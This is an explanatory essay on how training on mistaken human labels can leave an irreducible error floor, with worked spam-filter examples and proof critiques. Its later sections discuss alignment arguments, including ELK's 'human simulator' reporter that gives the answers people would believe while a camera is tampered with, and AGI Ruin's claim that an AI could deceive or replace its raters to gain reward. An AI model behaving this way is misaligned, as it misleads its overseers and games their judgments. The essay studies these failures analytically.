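# Excess-risk floors from human labels: when minimising human-judged error does not minimise true error

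## What is being minimised, and what is an excess-risk floor?

In supervised learning, a computer fits a rule to examples that come with answers. People often supply these answers by marking emails as spam, grading essays, or picking the better of two chatbot replies. Training then selects the rule that departs least from their answers. The rule's users usually want it to be right, which is a slightly different goal. If the rule that best matches people's answers is not the one that is most often right, training leaves an error, called an excess-risk floor, that more answers of the same kind do not remove.

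### The basic terms

A spam filter, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) uses as an example of human labelling, illustrates most of the vocabulary. The input, X, is an email. The true target, Y*, is the correct answer, spam or not spam. The human label, S, is the answer a person gave, which can differ from Y* because people sometimes misclassify emails. A predictor f is a rule that turns an email into an answer. The model class F is the set of predictors that training can choose from, for instance all rules of the form "spam if the message has more than k links", with one rule for each k.

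A loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Squared error is common when the answer is a quantity, so predicting 7 when the answer is 9 gives a loss of 4. The population risk of a predictor is its average loss over all the cases it could meet. For example, a filter that misfiles three emails in a hundred has a risk of 0.03 under the 0–1 loss. Nobody has all the emails needed to compute that average, so training uses the average loss over n labelled examples, called the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the predictor in F with the lowest empirical risk. If one rule contradicts 40 of 1,000 labels and another contradicts 55, ERM chooses the first.

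Some error can remain even for an ideal learner, because the input does not always determine the answer. Suppose the task is to guess from height alone whether a person is male, and 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male. The best guess at that height is "male", and it is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes classifier predicts the most probable class for every input, and its risk is the lowest of any predictor. In a small example in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), the less probable class occurs 20% of the time on half of the inputs and 10% of the time on the other half, so the Bayes classifier has a risk of 0.15.

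Excess risk is a predictor's risk minus the lowest risk any predictor can achieve. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which the label is positive with probability 0.9 at every input. The Bayes classifier always predicts "positive" and errs on 10% of cases. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example errs on about 18% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) however many examples it has, so its excess risk is about 0.08. This excess comes from the learning rule, and a better rule removes it without any change to the labels. For example, the error of a vote among nearby examples approaches 10% as the data grow, if the number of voters grows slowly with them.

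Von Luxburg and Schölkopf work with a single distribution of inputs and labels, and they say that for learning it does not matter whether labels vary because people make mistakes or because the classes overlap. This is true if the aim is to predict labels. A good learner approaches the Bayes classifier *of the labels*, and they connect that classifier to the truth only through their stated hope that wrong labels are fairly rare.

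### Two risks

Once labels and truth can come apart there are two risks to write down. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, sets them next to each other:

R*(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y*)]

R_H(f) = E[L(f(X), S)]

E stands for the average over the population. The true risk R* measures a predictor's error against the true target, using the loss ℓ that matters to the user. The human risk R_H measures its error against human labels, using the training loss L. Training can only use a sample estimate of R_H.

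The formulas differ in the labels (S in place of Y*) and in the loss (L in place of ℓ). Theorists often hold the loss fixed to isolate the effect of the labels, as Im and Grigas (2023) do in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do in *Label Noise*. This is rarely possible in practice, because the 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Training normally substitutes a smoother surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss. In a restricted model class, training on a surrogate can miss the best predictor even when every label is correct.

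Minimising the human risk R_H cannot minimise the true risk R* if no predictor minimises both, a condition called minimiser separation. A difference in value between the two risks is not enough to cause this. If R_H exceeded R* by the same amount for every predictor, both would rank all predictors in the same order. Rodriguez Dominguez proves that, under some regularity conditions, minimiser separation leads to an excess-risk floor as the data grow without limit.

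### A running example

Suppose that emails come in three groups, and that a filter can tell the groups apart and give each one its own answer.

| Group | Share of cases | Correct answer | People label it correctly | Answer that best fits the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bulk advertisements | 0.5 | spam | 0.9 | spam |
| 2. Newsletters the reader signed up for | 0.3 | not spam | 0.7 | not spam |
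| 3. Forged bank notices | 0.2 | spam | 0.4 | not spam |

People mislabel 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.26 of cases. Under the 0–1 loss, the filter that best fits their labels gives each group the answer that most people gave. That answer is correct for advertisements and newsletters, but for forged bank notices it is "not spam", because six people in ten take them for genuine. The filter therefore misclassifies only the forged bank notices, all of them, and its true risk is 0.20. The class also contains a filter that classifies all three groups correctly and has a true risk of zero, so the floor is 0.20.

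The trained filter has an error rate of 20%, compared with 26% for the people whose labels it learned from. Outperforming the labellers is therefore not evidence that a floor is absent.

If the 0.4 in group 3 rises to 0.6, people err on 22% of cases, only four points fewer than before. But most labels in every group are now correct, so the best-fitting filter is right everywhere and the floor drops from 0.20 to zero. The lowest human risk that any filter can reach is 0.22 in both versions (0.05 + 0.09 + 0.08), so a developer who tracks only how often the best-fitting filter disagrees with the labels will see 22% whether its true error is 20% or zero.

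### Estimation error, approximation error and the floor

Let f_n be the predictor that training finds from n labels, f_H the member of F with the lowest human risk, f_F the member of F with the lowest true risk, and f_all the best predictor of any kind. The total shortfall splits into three parts:

R*(f_n) − R*(f_all) = (R*(f_n) − R*(f_H)) + (R*(f_H) − R*(f_F)) + (R*(f_F) − R*(f_all))

From left to right, the terms are the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample; the floor, which comes from minimising the wrong risk; and the approximation error, which comes from a class too small to contain the best predictor. If several predictors tie for the lowest human risk, the floor is the smallest excess true risk among them. The usual decomposition, for example in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), involves a single risk, so it has no middle term, and its "excess error"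 is the sum of the other two. Excess true risk compares only predictors within F, so it leaves out the approximation error, which comes from the class and not from the labels.

Approximation error appears alone if the class contains only two filters, "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam". People mark 62% of the emails as spam, and 70% really are, so both human-judged and true error are lowest for "everything is spam", and the floor within this class is zero. That filter is wrong on 30% of emails, all of which is approximation error. If the class allows a separate answer for each group, the filter chosen using human labels has a true error of 20%, all of which is floor.

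Estimation error is the part that more data cures. Suppose that training takes a majority vote within each group, with the same odd number of labels from every group. The probability of ending with the wrong answer is then:

| Labels per group | Advertisements | Newsletters | Forged notices | Average true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 26% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% | 64.8% | 20.8% |
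| 25 | about 0% | 1.7% | 84.6% | 17.4% |
| unlimited | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

With more labels, the model learns to classify the newsletters correctly and the forged notices incorrectly. The average error dips below 20% before rising back, because a model trained on a small sample sometimes classifies the forged notices correctly by luck. The floor is the limit as the number of labels grows, so a model trained on few labels can have an error slightly below it.

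Im and Grigas prove a bound with a similar form. With high probability, the excess true risk of a predictor trained on noisy labels is at most 3Cρ + 4G(n). G(n) shrinks to zero as the sample grows and corresponds to estimation error. 3Cρ does not depend on n. Here ρ is an upper bound on the sum of the two error rates (spam marked as not spam, and the reverse) at any input, and C is the most that changing the label can change the loss. They call this constant term an irreducible error and liken it to approximation error. An upper bound cannot show that a floor exists, and they note that the irreducible error can be zero in special cases. The bound is also loose. Under the 0–1 loss, C is 1, and in the running example ρ is at least 0.6, so the bound on the excess is at least 1.8, even though the true risk cannot exceed 1.

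### How human labels go wrong

Slips are the most familiar kind of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as measurement, as psychologists treat a test score, and gives the example of an annotator who correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true once and marks it as false another time because they are tired or distracted. Such slips don't consistently favour one answer. With two possible answers, even someone who guesses without reading will be right half the time, so inattention alone cannot bring a group's accuracy down to 0.4. For that to happen, something must pull people towards the same wrong answer.

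Such a pull is a shared bias. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* gives the example that most people believe Los Angeles is west of Reno, when it is actually east. Surveying more people would only strengthen the apparent support for the wrong answer. Individual annotators can also have stable biases. In Chew and colleagues' illustration, an annotator who lacks medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time. Individual biases may partly cancel in a large and varied pool, but a misconception held by most of the pool does not.

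Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make this point about the usual quality checks, since people can agree while misreading a concept in the same way. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. Research on labelling has the same problem. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 sentence pairs, each labelled by four annotators, and found that error varied more between items than between annotators, with the odds of an error about nine times higher on ambiguous items. But they counted a label as an error when it differed from the consensus, so a mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct. They also derived the ambiguity measure from the annotations themselves, which probably inflates the ninefold figure.

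The remaining kind of error comes from the form that annotators fill in. If the form accepts only whole numbers, true scores of 6.8 and 7.4 both become 7, however careful the annotator is. Comparisons lose more information. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), annotators record which of two models answered each prompt better. One prompt is a critical medical question, on which a made-up answer would do far more damage than on the others. The record does not show this, so it cannot establish which model is better overall. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) finds that comparison data can fall short in this way even when annotators agree completely.

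Rodriguez Dominguez combines all three in one formula for numerical labels, S = Y* + ε + b(X) + (q(Y*) − Y*), where ε is the random error, b(X) the systematic distortion and q the compression that the format imposes. The formula is only an illustration, and real errors need not be additive.

### Is there a true target?

Rodriguez Dominguez lets Y* be any standard that the labels reveal only in part, and neither risk requires it to be an objective fact. It could be a laboratory result that arrives after the diagnosis, or the answer annotators would give after an hour's thought.

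For some tasks, researchers doubt that a single standard exists. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argues that teams manufacture "ground truth" through their choices about whom to recruit, how to frame the task and how to merge the answers. Its evidence includes a finding that annotators are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. On this view, disagreement carries information that a majority vote discards. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) draws the same distinction between a prescriptive view of labelling, with one correct label, and a descriptive view, with several valid ones.

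The argument has less force for factual tasks. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates cases with several valid answers from cases where an annotator misread the guidelines or lost concentration. The line can be hard to draw, because annotators disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses, as *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out. But disagreement alone does not show that several answers are valid, since doctors can differ over a tumour that is in fact malignant. Chew and colleagues propose looking at the pattern of disagreement. If it is concentrated on particular items, a single truth with some hard cases is a reasonable model. If it depends on who is annotating, and certain pairs of annotators regularly endorse each other's reasoning, each person may be applying a coherent standard of their own.

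The size of a floor depends on how the true target is defined. If the target in the running example is "whatever most people would say", the correct answer for group 3 becomes "not spam" and the floor of 0.20 disappears. That definition would be absurd for forged bank notices, because whether the bank sent a message doesn't depend on what people think. But it may be the most defensible definition for judging whether a joke is offensive, and a floor computed against some other standard would then reflect the choice of standard as much as any fault in the labels.

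## How does a wrong minimiser turn into a floor?

In the running example, training settles on the filter that lets forged bank notices through, because it contradicts 22% of the labels while the perfect filter contradicts 26%. The class has only eight filters, so training eventually reaches the best-fitting one. Other classes contain infinitely many predictors, and training may get ever closer to the best fit without reaching it. Rodriguez Dominguez's floor theorem, called Human-Bounded Intelligence, covers both cases.

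### The theorem

Let M_H be the set of predictors in F with the lowest human risk. The floor is the smallest excess true risk among them:

γ = inf { R*(f) − min R* : f in M_H }

Here min R* is the lowest true risk in F. The infimum, inf, is the smallest value in the set or, if there is none, the value that the members approach from above. In the running example, M_H contains one filter and γ is 0.20.

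The theorem has three assumptions:

1. All the information about the true target that reaches training comes through the human labels.
2. The human risk of the trained predictor f_n converges to the lowest human risk in F as the number of labels n grows.
3. The minimisers of the human risk are separate from those of the true risk, so that γ > 0.

It also needs three regularity conditions:

- Both risks attain their minimum at some predictor in F.
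- The true risk is lower semicontinuous. If a sequence of predictors converges to f, then R*(f) is no higher than the lowest level to which their true risks keep returning. The true risk may drop suddenly at the limit, but it may not jump up.
- If the human risks of a sequence of predictors approach the minimum, the sequence has its accumulation points in M_H. An accumulation point is a predictor to which some subsequence converges.

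The conclusion is that

lim inf (R*(f_n) − min R*) ≥ γ > 0 as n → ∞.

The limit inferior, lim inf, is the lowest level to which the excess keeps returning. So for any small margin, the excess true risk stays above γ minus that margin once there are enough labels. Because training samples are random, the bound holds in the same sense as the convergence in assumption 2. For example, if the human risk converges with probability one, the bound also holds with probability one.

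### The proof

1. Pick a subsequence of the trained predictors along which the excess true risk converges to its lim inf. The task is to show that this value is at least γ.
2. By assumption 2, the human risk along the subsequence converges to its minimum.
3. By compactness, some part of the subsequence converges to a predictor f_∞ in F.
4. By the condition on accumulation points, f_∞ belongs to M_H. Its excess true risk is therefore at least γ, by the definition of γ.
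5. By lower semicontinuity, the true risks along the way cannot converge to anything below R*(f_∞). The lim inf is therefore at least γ.

Rodriguez Dominguez takes the steps in a slightly different order, starting from an arbitrary accumulation point and then applying lower semicontinuity to the whole sequence. That does not quite work. Suppose training alternates forever between two best-fitting predictors with excess true risks of 0.2 and 0.3. Starting from the worse predictor would give a lower bound of 0.3, but the excess keeps returning to 0.2. Choosing the subsequence first fixes the proof without changing the theorem.

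The proof does not use assumption 1. Once training minimises the human risk, the outcome depends only on that risk and the class, so a laboratory result that training does not use makes no difference. The assumption matters more for the paper's information-theoretic and causal theorems, which concern what any learner could recover from the labels.

### Where the proof needs compactness

A class is compact if every sequence of its predictors has a subsequence that converges to a member of the class. Finite classes are compact. Classes with finitely many parameters are also compact if each parameter is confined to a closed and bounded range and the predictions vary continuously with the parameters. Without such limits, a minimum may not exist. For example, if a linear classifier can fit every label perfectly, its logistic loss keeps falling toward zero as its weights grow but never reaches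 it.

The condition on accumulation points does not require any such points to exist. If none do, the condition holds trivially and step 3 of the proof fails. An artificial example shows that the floor can then disappear. Suppose that the true answer is always 0, people always answer 1, and both risks use squared error. The class contains the constant predictors 2 and −1, plus an infinite sequence of square waves. The kth wave predicts 0.5 + r on half of the inputs and 0.5 − r on the other half, with r² = 0.75 + 1/k, and each wave switches between its two values twice as often as the one before. The kth wave's human risk and true risk are both 1 + 1/k.

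The lowest human risk in this class is 1. Only the constant 2 attains it, and its true risk is 4. The constant −1 has the lowest true risk, which is also 1, so γ is 3. But a procedure that returns the nth wave after n labels satisfies assumption 2, and its excess true risk goes to zero. This is possible because the waves' human risk approaches 1 even though the waves do not approach the constant 2.

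To see the role of compactness, let g(ε) be the lowest excess true risk among predictors whose human risk is within ε of the minimum, so that g(0) = γ. Compactness and lower semicontinuity ensure that g(ε) approaches γ as ε shrinks. In the running example, g(ε) is 0.20 for every ε below 0.04, because only the human-risk minimiser fits the labels that well, and it drops to zero at 0.04, where the perfect filter is included. With the square waves, g(0) is 3 but g(ε) is zero for every positive ε. If training stops early, with human risk still four points above the minimum, the model could be the perfect filter, and the theorem does not apply to it.

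Lower semicontinuity can fail too, most easily under the 0–1 loss. Suppose a spam filter scores each email and marks it as spam if the score is above zero. Half of the annotators label a certain kind of spam +1 (spam) and half label it −1 (not spam). Under a squared training loss, the best score for these emails is exactly 0, so the best-fitting filter misclassifies all of them. But the scores 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on converge to 0, and each of them classifies all of these emails correctly. This failure needs an exact tie, so it is a technicality for most purposes, but the conditions still need to be checked for each loss.

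### What the separation assumption leaves to prove

The theorem assumes that the best-fitting predictor is not also the most accurate one (assumption 3), and shows that the resulting gap carries over to the trained predictor. Anyone applying the theorem to a real set of labels must first establish that this assumption holds.

Rodriguez Dominguez writes that the two sets of minimisers "do not coincide", which could describe sets that differ but overlap. If they overlap, γ is zero, because a predictor with both the lowest human risk and the lowest true risk has no excess. If they are disjoint, every member of M_H has a positive excess. Compactness and lower semicontinuity guarantee that some member of M_H attains the infimum of these excesses, so γ is positive too. Under the theorem's conditions, including compactness, γ is therefore positive exactly when no predictor minimises both risks.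 Without compactness, infinitely many predictors could tie for the lowest human risk with excesses of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and γ would be zero even though the sets were disjoint.

A γ of zero means only that some best-fitting predictor is as accurate as any in the class. Training can still go badly. Suppose that exactly half of people recognise the forged bank notices. The perfect filter and the filter that passes the forgeries then both contradict 24% of the labels, so the sets overlap and γ is zero. If training takes a majority vote over an odd number of labels from each group, the vote on forged notices is equally likely to go either way at every sample size. The average true error therefore settles at 10%, and more labels do not reduce it.

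The size of the difference between the two risks is also a poor guide. Rodriguez Dominguez defines a human bias for each predictor, B_H(f) = R_H(f) − R*(f). A constant bias changes nothing, and even one that varies may not change which predictor comes first. Let f* be the most accurate predictor in the class and g any other. Then g fits the labels better than f* exactly when

B_H(f*) − B_H(g) > R*(g) − R*(f*).

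For g to have lower human-judged error than f*, the bias of f* must exceed that of g by more than the gap in their true errors. In the running example, the bias is 0.26 for the perfect filter and 0.02 for the filter that passes forgeries. The difference of 0.24 exceeds the 0.20 gap in true error, so the perfect filter has the higher human-judged error. If 60% of people recognise the forgeries instead of 40%, the biases are 0.22 and 0.06. The difference is then 0.16, which is less than 0.20, so the perfect filter has the lower human-judged error even though the bias still differs between the filters.

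### The PAC-Bayes and operator versions

Rodriguez Dominguez restates the floor in six mathematical frameworks and presents their agreement as evidence that the limit is structural. Two of them, PAC-Bayes and operator theory, use the same argument as the main theorem and must assume the same gap.

PAC-Bayes theory covers training procedures that produce a probability distribution Q over predictors. Its standard inequality gives an upper bound on the average population risk under Q: the average loss on the sample plus a penalty. The penalty grows as Q moves away from a distribution chosen in advance and shrinks as the sample grows. For a model trained on human labels, the inequality bounds the human risk from above, so it cannot supply a lower bound on the true risk.

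The lower bound comes from the theorem's assumption of minimiser separation, which says that every minimiser of the human risk has a true risk at least some positive γ_PAC above the minimum. The proof concentrates Q on these minimisers and gets the gap directly from the assumption, without using the PAC-Bayes inequality. For example, if Q puts 90% of its weight on the filter that passes forgeries and 10% on the perfect filter, the average true risk is 0.18, and it rises to 0.20 as the remaining weight moves to the filter that passes forgeries. The PAC-Bayes version extends the floor to randomised predictors, but it is not independent evidence that a floor exists.

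The operator version describes the true task as a linear operator T*, a rule that maps functions of the input to functions of the output. Human labels induce another operator T_H, and the bias is the difference B_H = T_H − T*. If the trained operator T_n converges to T_H, the triangle inequality gives

‖B_H‖ − ‖T_n − T_H‖ ≤ ‖T_n − T*‖ ≤ ‖B_H‖ + ‖T_n − T_H‖,

so the distance from the trained operator to the true one converges to ‖B_H‖. This part is correct, but it is about distance, and a floor is about risk.

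To get from distance to excess risk, the theorem requires the excess risk to be Lipschitz in the distance, meaning that it is at most K times the distance for some constant K. A floor needs the reverse, an excess risk of at least c times the distance for some positive c, which is what the proof uses. The Lipschitz condition does not imply this lower bound. Suppose that a school ignores errors of up to one point in a predicted essay grade and counts only the part beyond that. This loss is Lipschitz. If human graders always mark half a point too high, the trained model does the same, so its distance from the truth stays at half a point, but its excess risk is zero.

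Squared error, which Rodriguez Dominguez gives as an example, doesn't satisfy the stated inequality either. A constant error of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, and an error of 0.01 has a squared error of 0.0001, so no fixed c works for all small distances. A lower bound of c times the squared distance would be the natural replacement. That bound also has to measure distance on the inputs that the task contains. The operator norm is the largest disagreement over all possible input functions, and the two operators may agree on the ones in the task.

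### Pointing at strawberries

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had made this argument years earlier. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines training an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of a camera and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The developers want the AI to learn what a strawberry is, but the labels record when the button is pressed, which also happens for a convincing plastic strawberry. If the person at the button slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, a model that includes banana peels fits the data better than one that includes only strawberries. Yudkowsky concludes that, given a sufficiently capable AI, the most accurate model of the labels will always include the person who produces them.

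Whether a label error is random depends on the model's input. In the banana peel example, the slip is noise that no predictor can exploit if the input shows only the object, but it becomes predictable if the input also shows the control room floor.

The same thing can happen to the newsletters in the running example, 30% of which people mislabel as spam. Suppose the mislabelled newsletters are exactly the ones that arrive in the evening, when annotators are in a hurry. A filter without access to arrival times treats all newsletters alike and classifies them correctly. A filter with access to arrival times fits the labels better by marking evening newsletters as spam. The extra information reduces the lowest human risk from 0.22 to 0.13, but it raises the floor, because the true risk of the best-fitting filter rises from 0.20 to 0.29.

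### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop the argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. In their scenario, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. To predict the picture, the prediction model must in some way represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional component, the reporter, to use what the prediction model represents to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

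Training on examples labelled by people could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts the model's internal picture of events into a truthful answer. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. Both give the same answer wherever people are right. When people make a mistake, the simulator still matches the label, but the translator incurs a loss because its answer contradicts the label.

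This is a small example of minimiser separation. Suppose people misjudge one training video in a thousand, and each mistake is predictable from the video and actions. Under the 0–1 loss, the simulator has a human risk of zero and a true risk of 0.001, while the translator has a human risk of 0.001 and a true risk of zero. If training can find either, γ is 0.001.

Christiano and colleagues write in their main text that a single human mistake would favour the simulator, but their appendix refers, more accurately, to systematic errors. Suppose that on some kind of video each annotator has a 5% chance of pressing the wrong key, and nothing in the input indicates when. The correct answer is then still the best prediction of the label under the 0–1 loss, so the simulator and translator tie.

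Most of the ELK report covers the case in which people make no mistakes. The two reporters then have identical losses on the training data, the sets of minimisers overlap, and γ is zero. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a plain-language account of the problem, compares the outcome to a coin flip. The outcome matters because the reporter will later face situations unlike those in training. A stronger AI might find plans that fool people half the time, and a human simulator would then be wrong half the time. The floor theorem applies to both risks measured on one population, so it gives a floor of 0.001 or zero and does not cover this larger failure. A small floor is therefore little comfort in the vault scenario, because a mislabelled example tips training towards a reporter that fails outside the training population.

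### Can training tolerate some mistakes?

Christiano and colleagues regard label errors as the more tractable part of their problem. One of their proposals is to stop training the reporter to match human answers exactly. Training would instead compare each answer with a generated alternative and penalise the reporter only if a person judged its answer unambiguously worse. Honest answers that differ from what the person would have said would then go unpenalised unless the person is confidently wrong. A separate AI critic could point out possible mistakes, so that people withhold judgement more often in doubtful cases.

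They also suggest using so few labels that errors are unlikely to appear. If training needs only 10,000 labels, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough. At one error in 100,000, all 10,000 labels have about a 90% chance of being correct. This avoids the floor by limiting the amount of data, since even very rare errors would eventually appear in unlimited data.

The proposal most relevant to the theorem is to add a penalty that favours the translator. Suppose training minimises the human risk plus λ times a penalty, and the translator's penalty is lower by d. Training then selects the translator as long as its disagreements with the labels add less than λd to its human risk. With λ = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the translator could contradict just less than 5% of the labels and still be selected. This procedure violates assumption 2 by design, because it no longer converges to the lowest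 human risk. If λ shrank to zero as the data grew, the floor would return.

There is no obvious candidate for the penalty. Christiano and colleagues consider several, including penalties on complexity and computation time, and find a counterexample to each simple version. A later suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also gives a counterexample to this. A reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations that a person would find consistent with the video, which makes its answers vary more without making them more truthful.

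### Systematic errors by raters

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Item 20 describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so that the best explanation of their answers also predicts the errors. As a claim about fitting labels, this is the floor argument. Regularity also matters in practice, because a model can learn a simple pattern of errors from far fewer labels than an intricate one.

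Yudkowsky also claims that perfectly learning and maximising the rewards that human operators assign would kill the operators. That does not follow from a floor. A floor of 0.20 in a spam filter means misfiled email, and the theorem does not cover an AI that searches for highly rated actions. In item 18 of the list, he argues separately that an AI could obtain a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. The AI's behaviour would then change how the labels arise, whereas the floor theorem assumes a fixed population of inputs and labels.

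The best-known reply, Christiano's (2022) *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that real data will contain errors and that training will therefore favour models that predict the process behind the labels. Christiano adds that even if the training data had no errors, an AI with a good model of people could reuse it to predict their judgements, which is the tie from the vault scenario. Christiano's disagreements are mostly with Yudkowsky's confidence that the wider problem is close to hopeless, but one concerns labels. Christiano holds that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, so people could accurately label some work that they could not have done themselves. If so, separation may be less common than *AGI Ruin* suggests, but how much less depends on the task.

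Other critics question whether training actually produces the model with the lowest loss. A commenter on *article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al* argues that a reward reinforces whatever computations preceded it, so a flawed reward need not yield a model that exploits the flaw. This in effect challenges assumption 2. The theorem still holds, because it takes convergence as a premise, but that premise needs evidence for large neural networks trained by reinforcement. The objection is weaker for a spam filter with three groups of email, where counting votes is enough to find the minimum.

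The floor theorem doesn't show when the limit starts to matter, because it contains no rate of convergence. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* agrees with much of Yudkowsky's list but finds the same gap in its arguments, which rest on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and give no indication of how far away the trouble is. In the running example, where 60% of people mislabel forged notices, a majority vote needs about 130 labels from that group to settle on the wrong answer with 99% probability. If only 51% of people mislabelled them, it would need about 13,500, although the floor is 0.20 in both cases.

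## When do wrong labels leave the best predictor unchanged?

The floor theorem assumes that no predictor both fits human labels best and is most often right. Wrong labels alone do not make this assumption true. In the running example, people mark 30% of newsletters as spam, and the filter that best fits their labels still classifies every newsletter correctly. Whether the best predictor stays the same depends less on how many labels are wrong than on how the errors are distributed and which loss matters to the user.

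### The probability of a positive label

Take a task with two classes, positive and negative. Let η(x) be the probability that the true target is positive at input x, and η̃(x) the probability that the human label is positive there. People label a true positive as negative with probability ρ₁(x), and a true negative as positive with probability ρ₀(x). A positive label can therefore arise in two ways. Either the case is positive and someone labels it correctly, which has probability η(1 − ρ₁), or it is negative and someone labels it wrongly, which has probability (1 − η)ρ₀. Adding these gives

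η̃ = η(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − η)ρ₀.

In the running example, spam is the positive class and each message's true class is certain, so η is 1 for advertisements and forged bank notices and 0 for newsletters. The formula gives an η̃ of 0.9 for advertisements, 0.4 for forged notices and 0.3 for newsletters. Under the 0–1 loss, the Bayes classifier predicts "spam" where η is above one half and the filter that best fits the labels does so where η̃ is above one half, so the two disagree only on forged notices.

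Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, invert the formula to get η = (η̃ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), so anyone who knows the error rates can recover η from η̃, except at inputs where the two rates add up to one. At those inputs η̃ equals ρ₀ whatever η is, so the label carries no information about the true answer.

### Equal error rates

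Suppose that people are equally likely to err in either direction, so that ρ₁ = ρ₀ = ρ. This is called symmetric noise, and the formula becomes

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½).

If ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so η̃ stays on the same side of one half as η. For example, if η = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, then η̃ = 0.54. The errors shrink the margin from 0.10 to 0.04, a relative signal strength of 0.4, but "positive" is still the best answer. When the best answer stays the same at every input, the problem has noise immunity. If ρ is above one half, η̃ is on the opposite side of one half from η, and the best answer flips.

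Menon and colleagues prove that the Bayes classifier stays the same however the label error rate varies between inputs, as long as the rate is below one half and equal for both classes at each input. For example, annotators could mislabel 5% of short emails and 45% of long ones, whether or not they are spam, without changing the best spam filter.

A constant rate has a stronger consequence. A correct prediction then disagrees with the label with probability ρ, and a wrong one disagrees with probability 1 − ρ, so every classifier satisfies

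R_H(f) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R*(f).

With ρ = 0.3, classifiers with true risks of 0.10 and 0.20 have human risks of 0.34 and 0.38. The two risks rank all classifiers in the same order, so the floor is zero in every model class, however small. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) point out in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that a developer can also choose a model's settings by testing on the noisy labels. If the label-error rate varies between inputs, those with higher rates count for less in the human risk, so the classifier with the lowest human risk in a restricted class may not have the lowest true risk.

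### Unequal error rates

People often err more in one direction. A cautious annotator may miss many positives and rarely raise a false alarm. Cannings and colleagues cover this case by rearranging the formula for η̃:

η̃ − ½ = (η − ½)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)(1 − A), where A = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) / [(2η − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)].

Where ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below one, the best answer stays the same if A is below one and flips if A is above one. Inputs with η = ½ don't matter, because both answers are equally good there. A is zero when the two error rates are equal and negative when the errors favour the more probable class, so the answer doesn't flip in either case. A is largest when η is just above or below ½ and the errors favour the less probable class.

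Suppose people miss 40% of positives and wrongly flag 10% of negatives:

| η | Share of labels that are wrong | A | η̃ | Answer that best fits the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 0.75 | 0.55 | positive (right) |
| 0.7 | 31% | 1.5 | 0.45 | negative (wrong) |
| 0.3 | 19% | −1.5 | 0.25 | negative (right) |

The best answer changes at the input where 31% of labels are wrong, but not at the one where 37% are. With these error rates, most labels are positive only where η is above 0.8, so every input with η between 0.5 and 0.8 gets the wrong answer. If the truth is certain, the condition is simply that most labels at each input are correct.

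The requirement that ρ₀ + ρ₁ be below one is not always necessary. Suppose people label 80% of positives and 90% of negatives as positive. Then ρ₀ + ρ₁ = 1.1, and a positive label is slight evidence against the positive class. But at η = 0.9 the share of positive labels is 0.81, so the best prediction is still "positive", though only because people label most examples of both classes positive.

### From a small human excess to a small true excess

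Even if the best classifier is unchanged, a trained model may only come close to it. The second part of the theorem by Cannings and colleagues covers such models. Suppose that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is at most 2ρ* at every input, for some ρ* below one half, and that A is at most a*, for some a* below one. Then every classifier satisfies

excess true risk ≤ excess human risk / [(1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*)].

Here each excess is relative to the best classifier of any kind, not just the best in F. When a classifier gives the less probable answer at an input, it adds |2η − 1| to the true risk there and |2η̃ − 1| to the human risk. By the rearranged formula, the second amount is at least (1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*) times the first, which is why the bound holds.

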